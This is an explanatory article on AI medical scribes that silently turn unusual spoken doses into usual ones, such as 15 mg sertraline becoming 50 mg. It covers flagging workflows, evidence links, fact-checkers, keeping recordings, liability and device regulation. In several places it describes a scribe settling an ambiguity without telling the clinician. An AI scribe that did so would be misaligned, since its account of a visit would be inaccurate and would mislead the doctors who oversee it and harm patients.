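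A summary can also introduce normalization when the record is right. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, including one in which a patient's metformin dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. The AI summary attributed the increase to "worsening control" of the diabetes, a common reason to raise the dose, although the repeat blood test hadn't been done. A clinician caught the mistake by checking the full record, which a doctor relying on the summary usually wouldn't do.

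## Workflows that keep unusual content visible

Stricter prompts and video can reduce the errors in a draft, but some will remain, and a doctor working from memory will often miss the ordinary-looking ones. Software could flag doubtful content while someone can still check it. Medical transcriptionists, who typed up doctors' dictation before AI scribes existed, had a rule that if they weren't sure of a dose, they left a blank and flagged it.

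### The rule for a doubtful dose

The Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI) is an American body for transcriptionists. Its position statement *Verbatim Transcription* (2006) says transcriptionists should correct obvious slips in grammar and spelling. But if they are unsure and a change could affect the medical meaning, they should "leave a blank and flag it". They should never close up the gap, because the transcript would then look complete.

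*Book of Style & Standards for Clinical Documentation* (Bryan, 2020), the association's manual, keeps the rule of leaving a blank for speech that nobody can make out. In one example, a patient "was sent home on" a drug whose name is inaudible, and the transcriptionist types a row of underscores. A good transcriptionist could probably guess a likely drug, but the blank shows the doctor that a word is missing.

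In another example, a doctor dictates eight units of insulin, speech recognition writes 80, and an editor corrects it to eight. The Joint Commission (2015), which accredits American hospitals, describes a case in which nobody caught a transcription that listed 80 units instead of eight. The patient received the incorrect dose at a rehabilitation hospital and died.

Under a score sheet from AHDI (2024), a transcriptionist loses three points for a wrong dose, three for failing to flag a problem, and only one for misspelling a drug's name.

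But AHDI didn't want transcriptionists to flag everything. It wrote the 2006 statement to oppose hospitals that made them type exactly what they heard and send every discrepancy back to the doctor. AHDI said this caused backlogs and delayed billing. In one of Bryan's examples, a doctor dictates "Lipitor twenty two pills a day" and the transcriptionist types "Lipitor 20 mg 2 pills a day", with no flag. Lipitor comes in 20 mg tablets and nobody takes 22 of them a day, so a transcriptionist who knows what is usual can tell what the doctor meant.

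AHDI lets transcriptionists resolve an inconsistency if they can do so with confidence. Giving software the same freedom is risky, because in the noisy sertraline clinic it could calculate odds of 12.5 to 1 that the patient on 15 mg was taking 50 mg. A safer rule for scribes would depend on what the correction changes. The software can silently fix an error like the one in another of Bryan's examples, where speech recognition turns "a syncopal episode" (a faint) into "a single bowl episode", but it should never silently change a dose.

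Knowing what is usual still helps find what needs checking. The trade magazine For The Record advises transcriptionists to learn normal lab values so they can recognize outliers. It also quotes Debra Randolph, who manages documentation at a Florida cancer center and suggests looking in a drug book to see whether a doubtful dose exists.

### The 15 mg dose, step by step

Suppose the patient who is coming off sertraline says she is down to 15 mg a day, but her medication list still has 50 mg, from before she started tapering. A scribe could apply the transcriptionists' rule in seven steps.

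1. Keep the spoken value. The draft has "sertraline 15 mg daily", and the scribe also stores "fifty" as another possible hearing. A transcriptionist might have left a blank here, but showing the number gives the doctor something to check.
2. Compare it with the medication list and the usual range. The list has 50 mg, and the usual range is 50 to 200 mg a day. The drug reference has to include the liquid form, or the software will treat 15 mg as impossible.
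3. Flag the mismatch without changing the number. A message appears beside the dose: "Medication list has 50 mg. Please confirm."
4. Show the source words. The doctor clicks on the dose, reads "I'm down to fifteen now" and can play those few seconds of the recording.
5. Have the clinician confirm. The doctor has to choose a dose before signing.
6. Log the decision. The scribe stores what it heard, what it flagged, what the doctor chose and why. The doctor updates the medication list to 15 mg, so the same dose won't raise a flag next month.
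7. Audit a sample. Someone compares a selection of signed notes with the recordings, including notes that had no flags.

The second step needs both comparisons. Some people take 80 units of insulin, so a range check alone could miss the error the Joint Commission described, but a medication list showing 8 units would expose it.

A version of the fifth step already exists for ordinary dictation. Houston Methodist's *Full Dictation Transcription Changes* explains that three asterisks now mark inaudible words and that doctors can't sign until they have replaced them all. This makes the doctor enter something, but a doctor in a hurry could enter the usual dose.

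The same could happen with sertraline. If the recording is noisy, the doctor may not be able to tell "fifteen" from "fifty" either. A doctor who then chooses 50 mg because most patients take it makes the same mistake as the software, for the same reason. To find the right dose, the doctor needs new information, such as the patient's answer to a direct question or the label on the bottle. Both are easiest to get while the patient is still in the room, so the flag should appear before the visit ends.

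The table shows this for the clinic with 51 patients, 50 on 50 mg and one on 15 mg. Its assumptions are that every medication list shows 50 mg, the doctor asks the patient about each flag, and the patient gives the right dose. Except where noted, the software confuses the two numbers one time in five.

| How the scribe handles the dose | Average number of flags | Average number of wrong doses left |
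|---|---|---|
| Goes by sound alone, no flags | 0 | 10.2 |
| Also uses the prior, no flags | 0 | 1 |
| Goes by sound alone, flags doses that differ from the list | 10.8 | 0.2 |
| The same in a quiet room, with one mix-up in 100 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Flags every dose | 51 | 0 |

Flagging cuts the average number of wrong doses from 1 to 0.2, but the doctor has to ask roughly ten unnecessary questions. The remaining errors occur when "fifteen" sounds like "fifty", because 50 mg matches the list and raises no flag. A better microphone would help with both problems, and so would having the doctor repeat the dose aloud as "fifteen, one five".

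For the check to work, the software also has to compare the unusual value with the list and the usual range before it uses the prior to choose a dose. If it chooses 50 mg first, the draft will match both, and the doctor will never see a flag.

### What an evidence link can check

An evidence link lets a doctor go from a sentence in the note to the spoken words it is based on. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* describes this feature in one commercial scribe. When the doctor highlights text in the note, the matching passage lights up in the transcript, and a double click plays the audio.

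Transcriptionists had a simpler version called audio indexing. Bryan says they could mark the time in the recording next to a blank, so the doctor could jump straight to the unclear words. Abridge's users instead have to choose what to check. A doctor who thinks "sertraline 50 mg" looks fine has no reason to highlight it, so links work best combined with flags.

How much a link reveals also depends on the error.

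| Error in the note | What the doctor finds by following the link |
|---|---|
| "Sertraline 50 mg", because speech recognition misheard "fifteen" | A transcript that agrees with the note; only the audio exposes the error |
| "Gout", when the doctor said it might be gout | The word "might", if the doctor reads the passage closely |
| "Lungs clear", after a telephone call | No supporting passage, or an irrelevant one |
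| The patient's dizziness is missing | Nothing, because there is no sentence to highlight |

The limit in the last row is the most serious. A scribe could use the links in reverse to highlight the parts of the conversation that the note doesn't use, but that would usually be most of the conversation. In one set of rehabilitation sessions, therapists' notes contained about one word for every 13 spoken. The remark about dizziness would therefore be highlighted along with the small talk.

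Some hospitals use AI to summarize patients' stays from earlier notes instead of a conversation, and have added links from the summaries to those notes. For *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, ten trainee doctors at NYU Langone in New York edited summaries written by AI and by physicians, and eight hospital physicians evaluated them. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the trainees changed a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physicians' summaries, yet the evaluators found more inaccuracies in the AI ones. The hospital then linked every fact to its original note. It plans a randomized trial comparing doctors who have the whole tool with doctors who don't, so the trial won't isolate the effect of the links.

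Stanford tried a similar tool, MedAgentBrief, for ten weeks on a ward staffed by 11 physicians. epocrates reports that the tool drafted each summary, refined it, checked it for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the summaries were safe and errors were rare. The pilot suggests that source links are practical on a working ward, but it can't show how many errors the links helped doctors find.

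Links to earlier notes also can't expose an error in those notes, such as "daily" in the amlodipine patient's signed note.

### Checking a note against the patient's record

Software can also look up the evidence. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a text into short statements and searches the patient's record for facts relevant to each one. A language model then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record.

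The test used summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients, some written by clinicians and some by a language model. At least three clinicians labeled each of about 13,000 statements. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that the published version agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement among the clinicians was 88.5%.

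This doesn't prove that VeriFact checks facts better than a clinician. The researchers compared VeriFact with the clinicians' majority vote, which cancels out some individual mistakes, but compared individual clinicians with one another. The gap also depended on statement length. In the 2025 preprint, it was eight percentage points for whole sentences in the AI summaries (92.7% against 84.7%) and 0.3 points for shorter claims (88.8% against 88.5%).

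Clinicians mostly agreed about which statements the record supported. Among statements that at least one clinician had called unsupported, they agreed only about a third of the time. Selecting statements this way is bound to lower agreement, because it excludes those that everyone accepted. But a checker is meant to find unsupported statements, and the clinicians' labels are an unreliable standard for them.

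VeriFact also did worse on summaries written by clinicians, who knew things that weren't in the available records. In the preprint, its labels matched the clinicians' labels on about 79% of the statements in these summaries, even when the only options were "supported by the record" or "not supported". Chung and colleagues warn that its accuracy on an AI draft could fall toward that level if a doctor adds new information.

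VeriFact treats the existing record as the truth, which is a bigger problem for visit notes than for summaries of old records, because visits produce new information. If the record lists sertraline 50 mg, a correct note with the patient's new 15 mg dose would look unsupported, while a note that wrongly changed the dose to 50 mg would pass. Chung and colleagues suggest that software could use VeriFact's results to reject or revise text before a clinician sees it. That may be sensible for a summary, but in a visit note it could automatically replace new doses with old ones. A scribe should therefore check the note against the conversation and use the record only to flag discrepancies.

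Abridge has built its own checker. According to HIT Consultant, the company claims the checker caught 97% of "confabulations" in an internal test on more than 10,000 encounters, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. A catch rate is hard to judge without the false alarm rate, since software that flagged every sentence would catch 100%.

### Finding what the note left out

Access to the conversation doesn't solve the problem of omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used 500 pairs of notes to test whether AI judges that read both the transcript and the note could tell a sound note from a copy with one error. The error was a missing, added or altered fact. A judge would get 1 if it always scored the flawed copy lower and 0.5 if it guessed.

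Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. According to the paper, this is because the judge can look up a false statement but has no text to start from when something is missing. Doctors may not share this weakness. In a study the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

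The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The paper tested two ways of doing this:

- A series of separate steps flagged a note if a critical fact was missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. It also named the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.
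- A single prompt, with more room for the model to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. It cost about five cents a note, roughly a tenth as much, but it gave only a score.

Suppose 180 of 1,000 notes leave something out, the rate physicians reported in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues. At the test's rates, the separate steps would flag 44 of those 180 notes and 22 complete ones. The single prompt would flag 66 notes with omissions and 51 complete ones. Either way, more than 110 notes with omissions would get no flag.

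The single prompt also needed adjusting for real products. It flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10, which worked in the test because complete notes nearly always scored 10. The August 2026 audit confirmed no error in some of the commercial scribes' notes, but only 55.8% of those notes scored 10, so the same rule would have flagged the other 44%. Some of the flagged notes may have had real omissions that the audit's strict standard excluded.

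Neither method would reliably protect the patient who takes amlodipine every other day. The first looks only for critical facts, and a reviewer might not consider the reason for her schedule critical. Including less important facts raised its catch rate to 59.0%, but it then flagged 35.7% of complete notes. When a fact was missing from one part of the note but appeared in another, the separate steps caught none of the omissions and the single prompt caught 4 of 57. If "every other day" were in the history but not the medication list, both methods would probably miss the omission.

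Some researchers want software to restore missing content as well as flag it. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn the transcript into a knowledge graph, a network of the medical concepts in the conversation with links to the lines where they came up. The software looks for each concept in the draft, in the same or similar words. It then gives a language model a list of the missing concepts, with up to two supporting lines for each, and prompts the model to add every concept that those lines support.

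Hossain and colleagues tried this on 45 recorded rehabilitation sessions and 40 simulated consultations, using drafts from four models. They measured recall, the share of the content in a clinician's note that also appeared in the AI note. Recall rose in every condition, by up to 5.59 percentage points when they counted medical concepts and up to 7.08 when they counted individual claims.

This method could restore the amlodipine patient's dizziness, since dizziness is a medical concept missing from the draft. But it might not restore the reason for her schedule, because it uses the concepts in the graph and discards the relationships between them. The new sentence could be "Patient reports dizziness", with nothing about the daily tablet that caused it. If the draft had "daily" instead of "every other day", the software might find amlodipine in both places and add nothing.

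The way the researchers measured recall also limits what the gains mean for unusual details, because an AI note gets no credit for including something the patient said if the clinician's note leaves it out. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes an alternative in which clinicians choose the facts a summary should contain and several AI models check whether they are there. In a test with actors posing as patients, "every other day" could be one of the required facts. The method wouldn't help with an unusual detail that nobody had anticipated.

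### Too many flags

Flags take time to review, as AHDI's complaint about backlogs suggests. Scribes save clinicians roughly 15 minutes per clinic day, and reviewing 30 flags at half a minute each would use all of it.

Checking every statement by hand would take far longer. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements three times each, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, a note with 30 statements would take more than an hour. Those clinicians had to search long hospital records, so checking a note against a single conversation should be much quicker, but it would probably still take too long to do after every visit.

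The Stanford pilot suggests that doctors may have little time to spare. TechTarget reports that they saved an average of 2.9 minutes per summary, but the saving wasn't statistically significant. Three of the ten doctors who answered a survey reported more mental effort than before. The pilot doesn't show whether checking the links added to their effort.

False alarms also lead doctors to ignore flags. In the noisy sertraline clinic, about 10 of every 11 flags concern patients who actually take 50 mg. A doctor who finds 50 mg correct ten times may not ask the eleventh patient.

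Reducing mishearings and flagging only the errors that matter most is better than removing the flags that doctors nearly always dismiss. In this clinic, removing those flags would remove the warning about 15 mg of sertraline, which one patient needs. AHDI similarly penalizes a wrong dose more than a misspelling. A scribe could always flag a changed dose or allergy but never a change of wording.

Flags and quotations don't have to make the note longer, because the scribe can store them separately. But an unusual value that has been confirmed is worth a few extra words in the note. The next doctor who reads "sertraline 15 mg daily (reducing dose, confirmed with patient)" will be less likely to mistake 15 for a typing error.

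### How long to keep the recording

Links and audits work only while there is a record of what was said to compare the note with. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* argues that deleting patients' exact words can erase their account. It also warns that stored recordings can conflict with rules on keeping personal data, attract hackers and create legal trouble if they differ from the signed note.

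Huang and colleagues add that a recording may include information about relatives and friends who never agreed to it. They want clear policies on what counts as the official record, who can see the transcripts and how long they are kept.

The table compares some possible policies. The second is the one that Abridge followed in the Hawaii pilot.

| Policy | What people can still check | Main drawback |
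|---|---|---|
| Delete audio and transcript at signing | Nothing | Nobody can audit the signed notes |
| Delete both after 30 days | Any error that someone notices within a month | The evidence may be gone by the next visit |
| Delete the audio and keep the transcript | Omissions, and doubts that became definite | A misheard dose looks correct |
| Keep only the passages behind flagged content | Disputed doses | Errors that raised no flag leave no evidence |
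| Keep everything for a random sample of consenting patients | How often errors occur | Most patients can't use it to correct their own notes |
| Keep everything indefinitely | Almost any spoken detail | The greatest risk to privacy |

Keeping only the transcript reveals less about the patient than keeping the audio too, but it leaves no recording to check the transcript against. If speech recognition wrote "fifty" when the patient said "fifteen", the only remaining record would show the wrong dose.

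A reasonable policy would be to keep both until the doctor has signed the note, the patient has had time to read it and any audit is finished. Thirty days could be enough if patients get their notes promptly. With permission, a clinic could keep a small random sample for longer to measure how well its scribe works.

### What clinics have tried

Clinics already use several parts of the workflow, but few have measured whether they catch errors.

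| Step | Use in clinics or hospitals | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mark unclear speech and make the doctor resolve it | Routine for dictation at Houston Methodist | How often doctors fill the gap correctly |
| Compare spoken doses with the medication list and flag mismatches | Proposed here; nobody seems to have published a test with an ambient scribe | How many errors it would catch, and how many false alarms it would raise |
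| Link the note to its source | Available in Abridge; used for hospital summaries at NYU Langone and Stanford | Whether doctors find more errors with links |
| Check statements automatically | Part of the Stanford pilot; VeriFact's results come from old records | How well it works on new information from a visit |
| Look for missing facts automatically | Tested on collections of transcripts and notes | Whether it helps doctors before they sign |
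| Log how doctors resolve each flag | Proposed here | Whether the log would reveal careless confirmations |
| Audit a sample of notes | Tried in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues | How many errors a comparison with recordings would add |

The audit is probably the easiest step to adopt. Taylor and colleagues asked each doctor to rate ten drafts on each of two days, and entering the answers took a median of 38 seconds per note. But doctors rating from memory can easily miss an unusual dose that the software replaced with the usual one. Taylor and colleagues also propose tracking how many notes doctors leave unedited or edit heavily, since a change could mean that the software has become less accurate or that doctors are paying less attention.

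Comparing notes with recordings would help, but a small random sample would contain few normalized doses. If one note in 200 had one, the 356 notes in the pilot would include about two. An auditor would find more by searching the transcripts for unusual doses and checking those notes first. The auditor would also need to listen to some recordings whose transcripts showed only normal doses, because the search would miss a misheard "fifteen".

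## Who answers for a normalized note

When a normalized entry leads to an injury, the patient could sue the doctor who signed the note, the colleague who relied on it, the hospital or clinic that chose the scribe, or the vendor. No court seems to have decided how to divide liability among them, so lawyers and insurers start from the ordinary rules of negligence. The patient has to show it is more likely than not that a defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and caused her injury.

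### A fall on the stairs

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes amlodipine 5 mg every other day, and the scribe drafts "amlodipine 5 mg daily". The doctor signs the note, and the vendor deletes the recording after 30 days. A month later, a colleague renews the prescription from the note, and the dose on the label is one tablet a day. The patient assumes her doctors have changed the treatment, follows the label, faints on the stairs and breaks her hip.

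| Defendant | Duty | Breach she could allege | Weak point in causation | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing doctor | Reasonable care, including over the record | Approved "daily" after hearing "every other day" | A careful reading might have missed it too | What she said; how the doctor reviewed the draft |
| Colleague | Reasonable care in prescribing | Renewed the drug without asking how she took it | Few, if she would have mentioned her schedule | What the colleague asked and could see |
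| Hospital or clinic | Safe systems of work | Didn't test or audit the scribe, or left no time for review | An audit might not have found the fault | Audit results, training records and schedules |
| Vendor | A reasonably safe design, though its duty to patients is less settled | The software wrote a schedule she never gave, with no warning | The doctor had a chance to correct it | Transcript, test results and software settings |

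All four could also deny that the tablets made her faint. Her best evidence is that daily tablets had made her dizzy before, but if the draft also left out the dizziness, she can't use the note to prove it. The defendants could argue that she should have asked about the new label, and in many places a court that agreed would reduce her damages.

The colleague can reply that doctors have to rely on one another's signed notes. That defense is weaker if the colleague could also see the patient's refill dates, which showed 30 tablets lasting 60 days.

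### The doctor who signed

The signing doctor heard the patient, could have asked a follow-up question, and was the last person to see the draft before others relied on it. If signing carried no responsibility, busy doctors would have less reason to read drafts.

Insurers and professional bodies mostly hold the clinician responsible for the note. McDonald (2026), writing for the Australian insurer MDA National in *Lost in ‘transcription’*, says that notes in the record count as approved "regardless of whether the clinician has checked them or not". The Health Professional Councils Authority, an official body in New South Wales, tells clinicians more bluntly in *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*, "You, and only you, are responsible for your records."

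McDonald's worked example shows how a poor note can hurt a doctor who treated the patient well. Anna, who has come for a check after knee surgery, mentions calf pain on her way out. The doctor examines her, diagnoses a likely blood clot and starts apixaban, a drug that prevents clotting. Anna later complains to the national regulator, and the doctor has to defend the care using the scribe's note. The note says Anna reported that one calf was 3.5 cm larger than the other, when in fact the doctor measured the difference. It also records the treatment only as "anticoagulant medication".

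But responsibility for a record isn't the same as liability for an injury. In a negligence claim, the court compares the doctor's conduct with that of a reasonable doctor. Signing "amlodipine 500 mg" would be hard to defend, but signing a mistaken "daily" is easier to defend if most careful doctors would have missed the error twelve visits later. So the more ordinary an error looks, the harder it is for the patient to recover anything from the doctor.

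Even a doctor who signed without reading might escape liability. If careful reading catches three in ten errors like this one, the error would probably have got through anyway, and a court applying the usual standard of proof could find that the failure to read didn't cause the fall. Some US states compensate patients for a lost chance, which would help the patient. Without a measured rate at which doctors catch errors in scribes' drafts, both sides would have to rely on expert opinion.

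In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians could be held legally responsible for errors they have limited control over. The Scottish defense union MDDUS argues in *AI in the NHS must support doctors* that AI shouldn't transfer new risks onto doctors. Both objections apply more strongly to normalized errors than to absurd ones.

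Insurance may not cover every part of such a claim. Hitzeroth (2026), writing for South African doctors in *AI scribing in healthcare*, says the defense organization Medical Protection helps with negligence claims about a member's own judgment or actions but wouldn't normally cover a failure of the software itself. A claim that the doctor approved a wrong note should be covered, but a doctor who had promised to pay the vendor's legal costs might have to pay them alone. Hitzeroth advises caution about signing such promises.

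### The organization that chose the scribe

A doctor with a dozen notes to sign may have had no say in the choice of scribe, its template or the number of appointments. The hospital or clinic usually controls all three, and it can look for patterns across thousands of notes. If an audit had found that the scribe often got dosing schedules wrong and the hospital had warned nobody, the patient would have a strong claim against the hospital. A hospital is also generally liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs, so the patient may not need to prove that it chose the software carelessly.

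NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls liability for AI "complex and largely uncharted". The hospital trust or primary care provider also has a "non-delegable" duty to the patient, which means that it can hand over the work but not the responsibility. If nobody can establish which party is liable, or the supplier has too little cover, the claim may fall to the trust or provider, which could still sue the supplier.

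Published advice could help a patient show what a careful hospital would have done. Healthcare Dive lists precautions that experts recommend, including a pilot, review of the note soon after the visit, prompts to confirm drugs and doses, and ongoing audits. In *Transforming Healthcare*, the law firm Kennedys names inadequate training as another source of risk for clinics.

The hospital could reply that refusing useful technology also carries risks. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, suggests that courts could eventually view a failure to adopt new tools as harmful. That may be a reason to use a scribe, but it doesn't excuse the hospital from checking the scribe's work.

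The hospital has a better defense on causation. If one note in 200 contained a normalized dose, a random audit of 100 notes would have a 61% chance of including none (0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.61). The hospital could argue that the audit it skipped would probably have found nothing. A targeted audit of unusual doses would make that argument much weaker.

### The vendor that designed it

Only the vendor can change how its model weighs an unusual dose against a common one, and it can test that behavior before any patient depends on it. Healthcare Dive reports that when a patient says something unclear, an AI scribe settles the ambiguity without telling the clinician. The lawyer Jennifer Geetter says a person would be more comfortable raising a question. A patient could argue that the scribe's main defect was failing to warn the clinician, since any listener can mishear a word.

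The vendor's best argument is that favoring the usual dose prevents more errors than it causes, as it did in the invented sertraline clinic. Flagging mismatches left even fewer wrong doses there, though it also raised some unnecessary questions. Many US courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against the cost and drawbacks of a safer alternative, so they would consider this kind of evidence. But courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under those rules.

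Vendors can also point out that they supply only a draft. The pediatrician Elizabeth Vainder observes in *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026) that the phrase "a physician in the loop" sounds reassuring but also defines where responsibility lies. She asks whether developers should share that responsibility. There is a good case that they should for normalized errors, because a vendor can foresee that doctors will miss some ordinary-looking mistakes and so can't reasonably treat their review as a complete safeguard.

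The vendor's own test results could matter a great deal. The Criterion AI's *AI Medical Scribe Litigation Playbook*, a guide for patients' lawyers, gives the example of a vendor that knows its scribe misstates 2% of doses. If the vendor didn't tell the hospital, the patient could sue the vendor for failure to warn.

### What contracts and disclaimers change

A contract between a hospital and a vendor can decide which of them finally pays, but it can't take away the claim of a patient who never agreed to it. Suppose a court awards her £200,000 against the hospital, and the vendor is half at fault. If the contract caps the vendor's share at £40,000, the hospital pays the other £160,000.

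Outsiders can rarely tell how common such caps are. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that vendors' indemnification clauses, which set out who covers whose losses, are confidential. NHS England advises organizations to settle who is responsible for templates they design themselves, since a vendor could blame an error on a heading it didn't write.

A disclaimer telling doctors to check every draft helps the vendor show that it warned them, but it doesn't show that the warning was enough, particularly if the app lets a doctor sign 12 notes in a minute. A patient who agrees to be recorded hasn't agreed to a wrong dose, so that consent doesn't settle who is responsible either.

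### Proving what she said

Without the recording, a patient who disputes a signed note has only her own account to offer. *Is AI A OK*, an article for Australian family doctors, explains that when a doctor and patient disagree about a consultation, courts often prefer the doctor's account if the record supports it.

A doctor who can't remember a visit may instead testify about their usual practice. Kennedys expects scribes to reduce the need for such testimony and to narrow disputes about what happened. Accurate notes should do this, but with a normalized note, the entry, the doctor's faded memory and the usual way of taking amlodipine would all support "daily". They would look like separate pieces of evidence, although all three could reflect the same expectation.

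What survives also affects whom she can blame.

| Surviving evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Signed note only | Nothing about where "daily" came from |
| Draft and edit history | Whether the scribe or the doctor introduced it |
| Transcript with "every other day" | That the error came after speech recognition |
| Transcript with "every day" | Either a misheard word or what she actually said |
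| Clear audio | What she said |

Deleting the recording can hurt either side. If the patient had said "every day" and later misremembered, the audio would have cleared the doctor. Gerke and Simon (2025) warn in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* that after a clinic destroys a recording, doctors who rely on memory may be unable to find errors in a transcript that nobody properly checked.

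Courts can penalize a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected a claim, for example by letting a jury assume the evidence was unfavorable. Routine deletion before then is usually safer for the clinic, unless the law required it to keep the recording. Here the vendor deleted the audio a month before the new prescription, when nobody had reason to expect a lawsuit. The refill dates could still show how the patient took her tablets, but not what she told the doctor.

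According to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, there is no established standard for audit trails of how software generates a note. A hospital might therefore keep the signed note but have no record of which model version wrote it or what the first draft contained.

### Lawsuits over accuracy and over consent

Healthcare Dive reported in September 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. No settlement over a scribe's accuracy seems to be public either. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, cautioned that there may still be cases, because they take a long time to work through the courts.

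Patients have sued over consent, which is a separate issue. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes proposed class actions alleging that health care providers illegally recorded visits with AI scribes without proper consent. Such a claim can go ahead even if the note is entirely correct. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, cites this litigation in its *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians* as a reason to obtain meaningful consent.

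Gerke and Simon also describe *US v. Hollern*, a criminal case about the use of patient recordings rather than a scribe's accuracy. Patients had agreed to let a chiropractor record them for medical purposes, but he used the recordings to coach others in selling long courses of treatment. A court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law.

Lawsuits over recording patients without consent could make lawsuits over inaccurate notes harder to win. A clinic worried about privacy claims has a reason to delete its recordings quickly. If it does, a patient with a wrong dose in her record loses her best evidence.

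### When a scribe counts as a medical device

Medical device rules affect what a vendor has to demonstrate before selling a product and what it has to report afterward, but they don't decide who compensates the patient. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (Gerke, Simon and Roman, 2025) states that current AI transcription tools aren't regulated as medical devices in the United States. Others, not the Food and Drug Administration, therefore have to ensure that the tools are safe. Gerke and Simon are more cautious elsewhere, writing that scribes are unlikely to be devices as long as they only transcribe and don't interpret or analyze patient records.

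In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 29, 2026), the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) says that whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. A scribe that only summarizes a visit for a clinician to review isn't a medical device. The same software becomes one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even if the maker adds a disclaimer.

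Previously, a supplier had to register its scribe as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, to join the NHS supplier registry. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice* argues that scribes are "inference machines" because they judge what is important enough to include. The college expects that clinicians and trusts will bear more of the responsibility for errors. It describes the software accurately, but the MHRA's test depends on what the maker intends a product to do, and writing any summary involves judging what is relevant.

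Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) similarly treats a scribe as a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or tests, but not if it turns conversations into records without adding clinical content or suggestions that the health professional didn't explicitly state. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the agency is preparing to act against suppliers whose scribes qualify as devices but lack approval.

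The evidence for Canada is thinner. A participant at the meeting the C.D. Howe Institute described said that scribes generally fall outside Health Canada's device rules, unlike AI that supports diagnosis or clinical decisions.

| Country | Basic scribe | What clinicians have to do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably not a device | Finalize the note, for which they are responsible by precedent |
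| United Kingdom | Not a device | Review, validate and approve the output before relying on it for care |
| Canada | Generally not a device | In Ontario, possibly confirm their review in future |
| Australia | Not a device | Obtain consent and verify what enters the record |

NHS England and the MHRA set out the British duty in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). The letter also asks hospital boards to secure contractual rights to audit suppliers and address poor performance, including when a supplier updates its model.

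Ontario's auditor recommended requiring clinicians to confirm that they have reviewed each AI-generated note before it becomes final. This would create a dated record of who approved the note, which could help a patient show that the doctor accepted the wrong dose. But if doctors must tick a box to finish every note, a tick is weak evidence that they read it. Prompting them to confirm the dose itself would provide better evidence.

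British rules may change again. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on September 10, and the government has not yet responded. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, issued guidance on AI liability the same day. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, is also examining scribes in hospitals (*The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*).

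### Correcting a slip of the tongue

Suppose a doctor says "amlodipine fifty milligrams" but means five, and the scribe writes 5 mg. The correction is right, and a good transcriptionist might have made it too. But the software has replaced a spoken dose with a likely one, as it did when it changed "every other day" to "daily". The MHRA's and TGA's published examples don't cover this case, so the answers below are inferences from their general tests.

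| What the scribe does | Likely status in the UK and Australia |
|---|---|
| Changes a dose by accident | Still a recorder, but a faulty one |
| Changes unlikely doses by design, without telling anyone | Unsettled |
| Keeps the spoken dose and points out that the medication list differs | Probably a recorder |
| Recommends a more suitable dose for the patient | A clinical adviser, and so a device |

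An accidental change probably doesn't alter the scribe's status, because the MHRA says that unintended outputs don't in themselves create a new intended purpose. A deliberate change is harder to classify. The corrected dose is clinical content that the doctor never stated, which seems to fail the TGA's test. It also goes "beyond what was discussed", and the MHRA's examples say that an ordinary scribe isn't intended to provide such information. The vendor could still call the change error correction, like fixing a misspelling. In the United States, choosing a dose because it is more plausible looks like interpretation, but all speech recognition relies on plausibility to some extent.

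The tests could also discourage the safer design, because a cautious vendor could leave out warnings to avoid device regulation. A regulator might treat a message such as "15 mg is below the usual range" as clinical advice, since it is a visible feature that applies medical knowledge to one patient. But a model that silently changes 15 mg to 50 mg may still count as a recorder, as long as its vendor never intended the change.

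The MHRA's guidance already allows scribes to prompt clinicians about missing data. The agency could add an example that allows scribes to flag a dose that differs from the medication list. It could add another that treats the deliberate, silent replacement of a spoken dose as a medical function.
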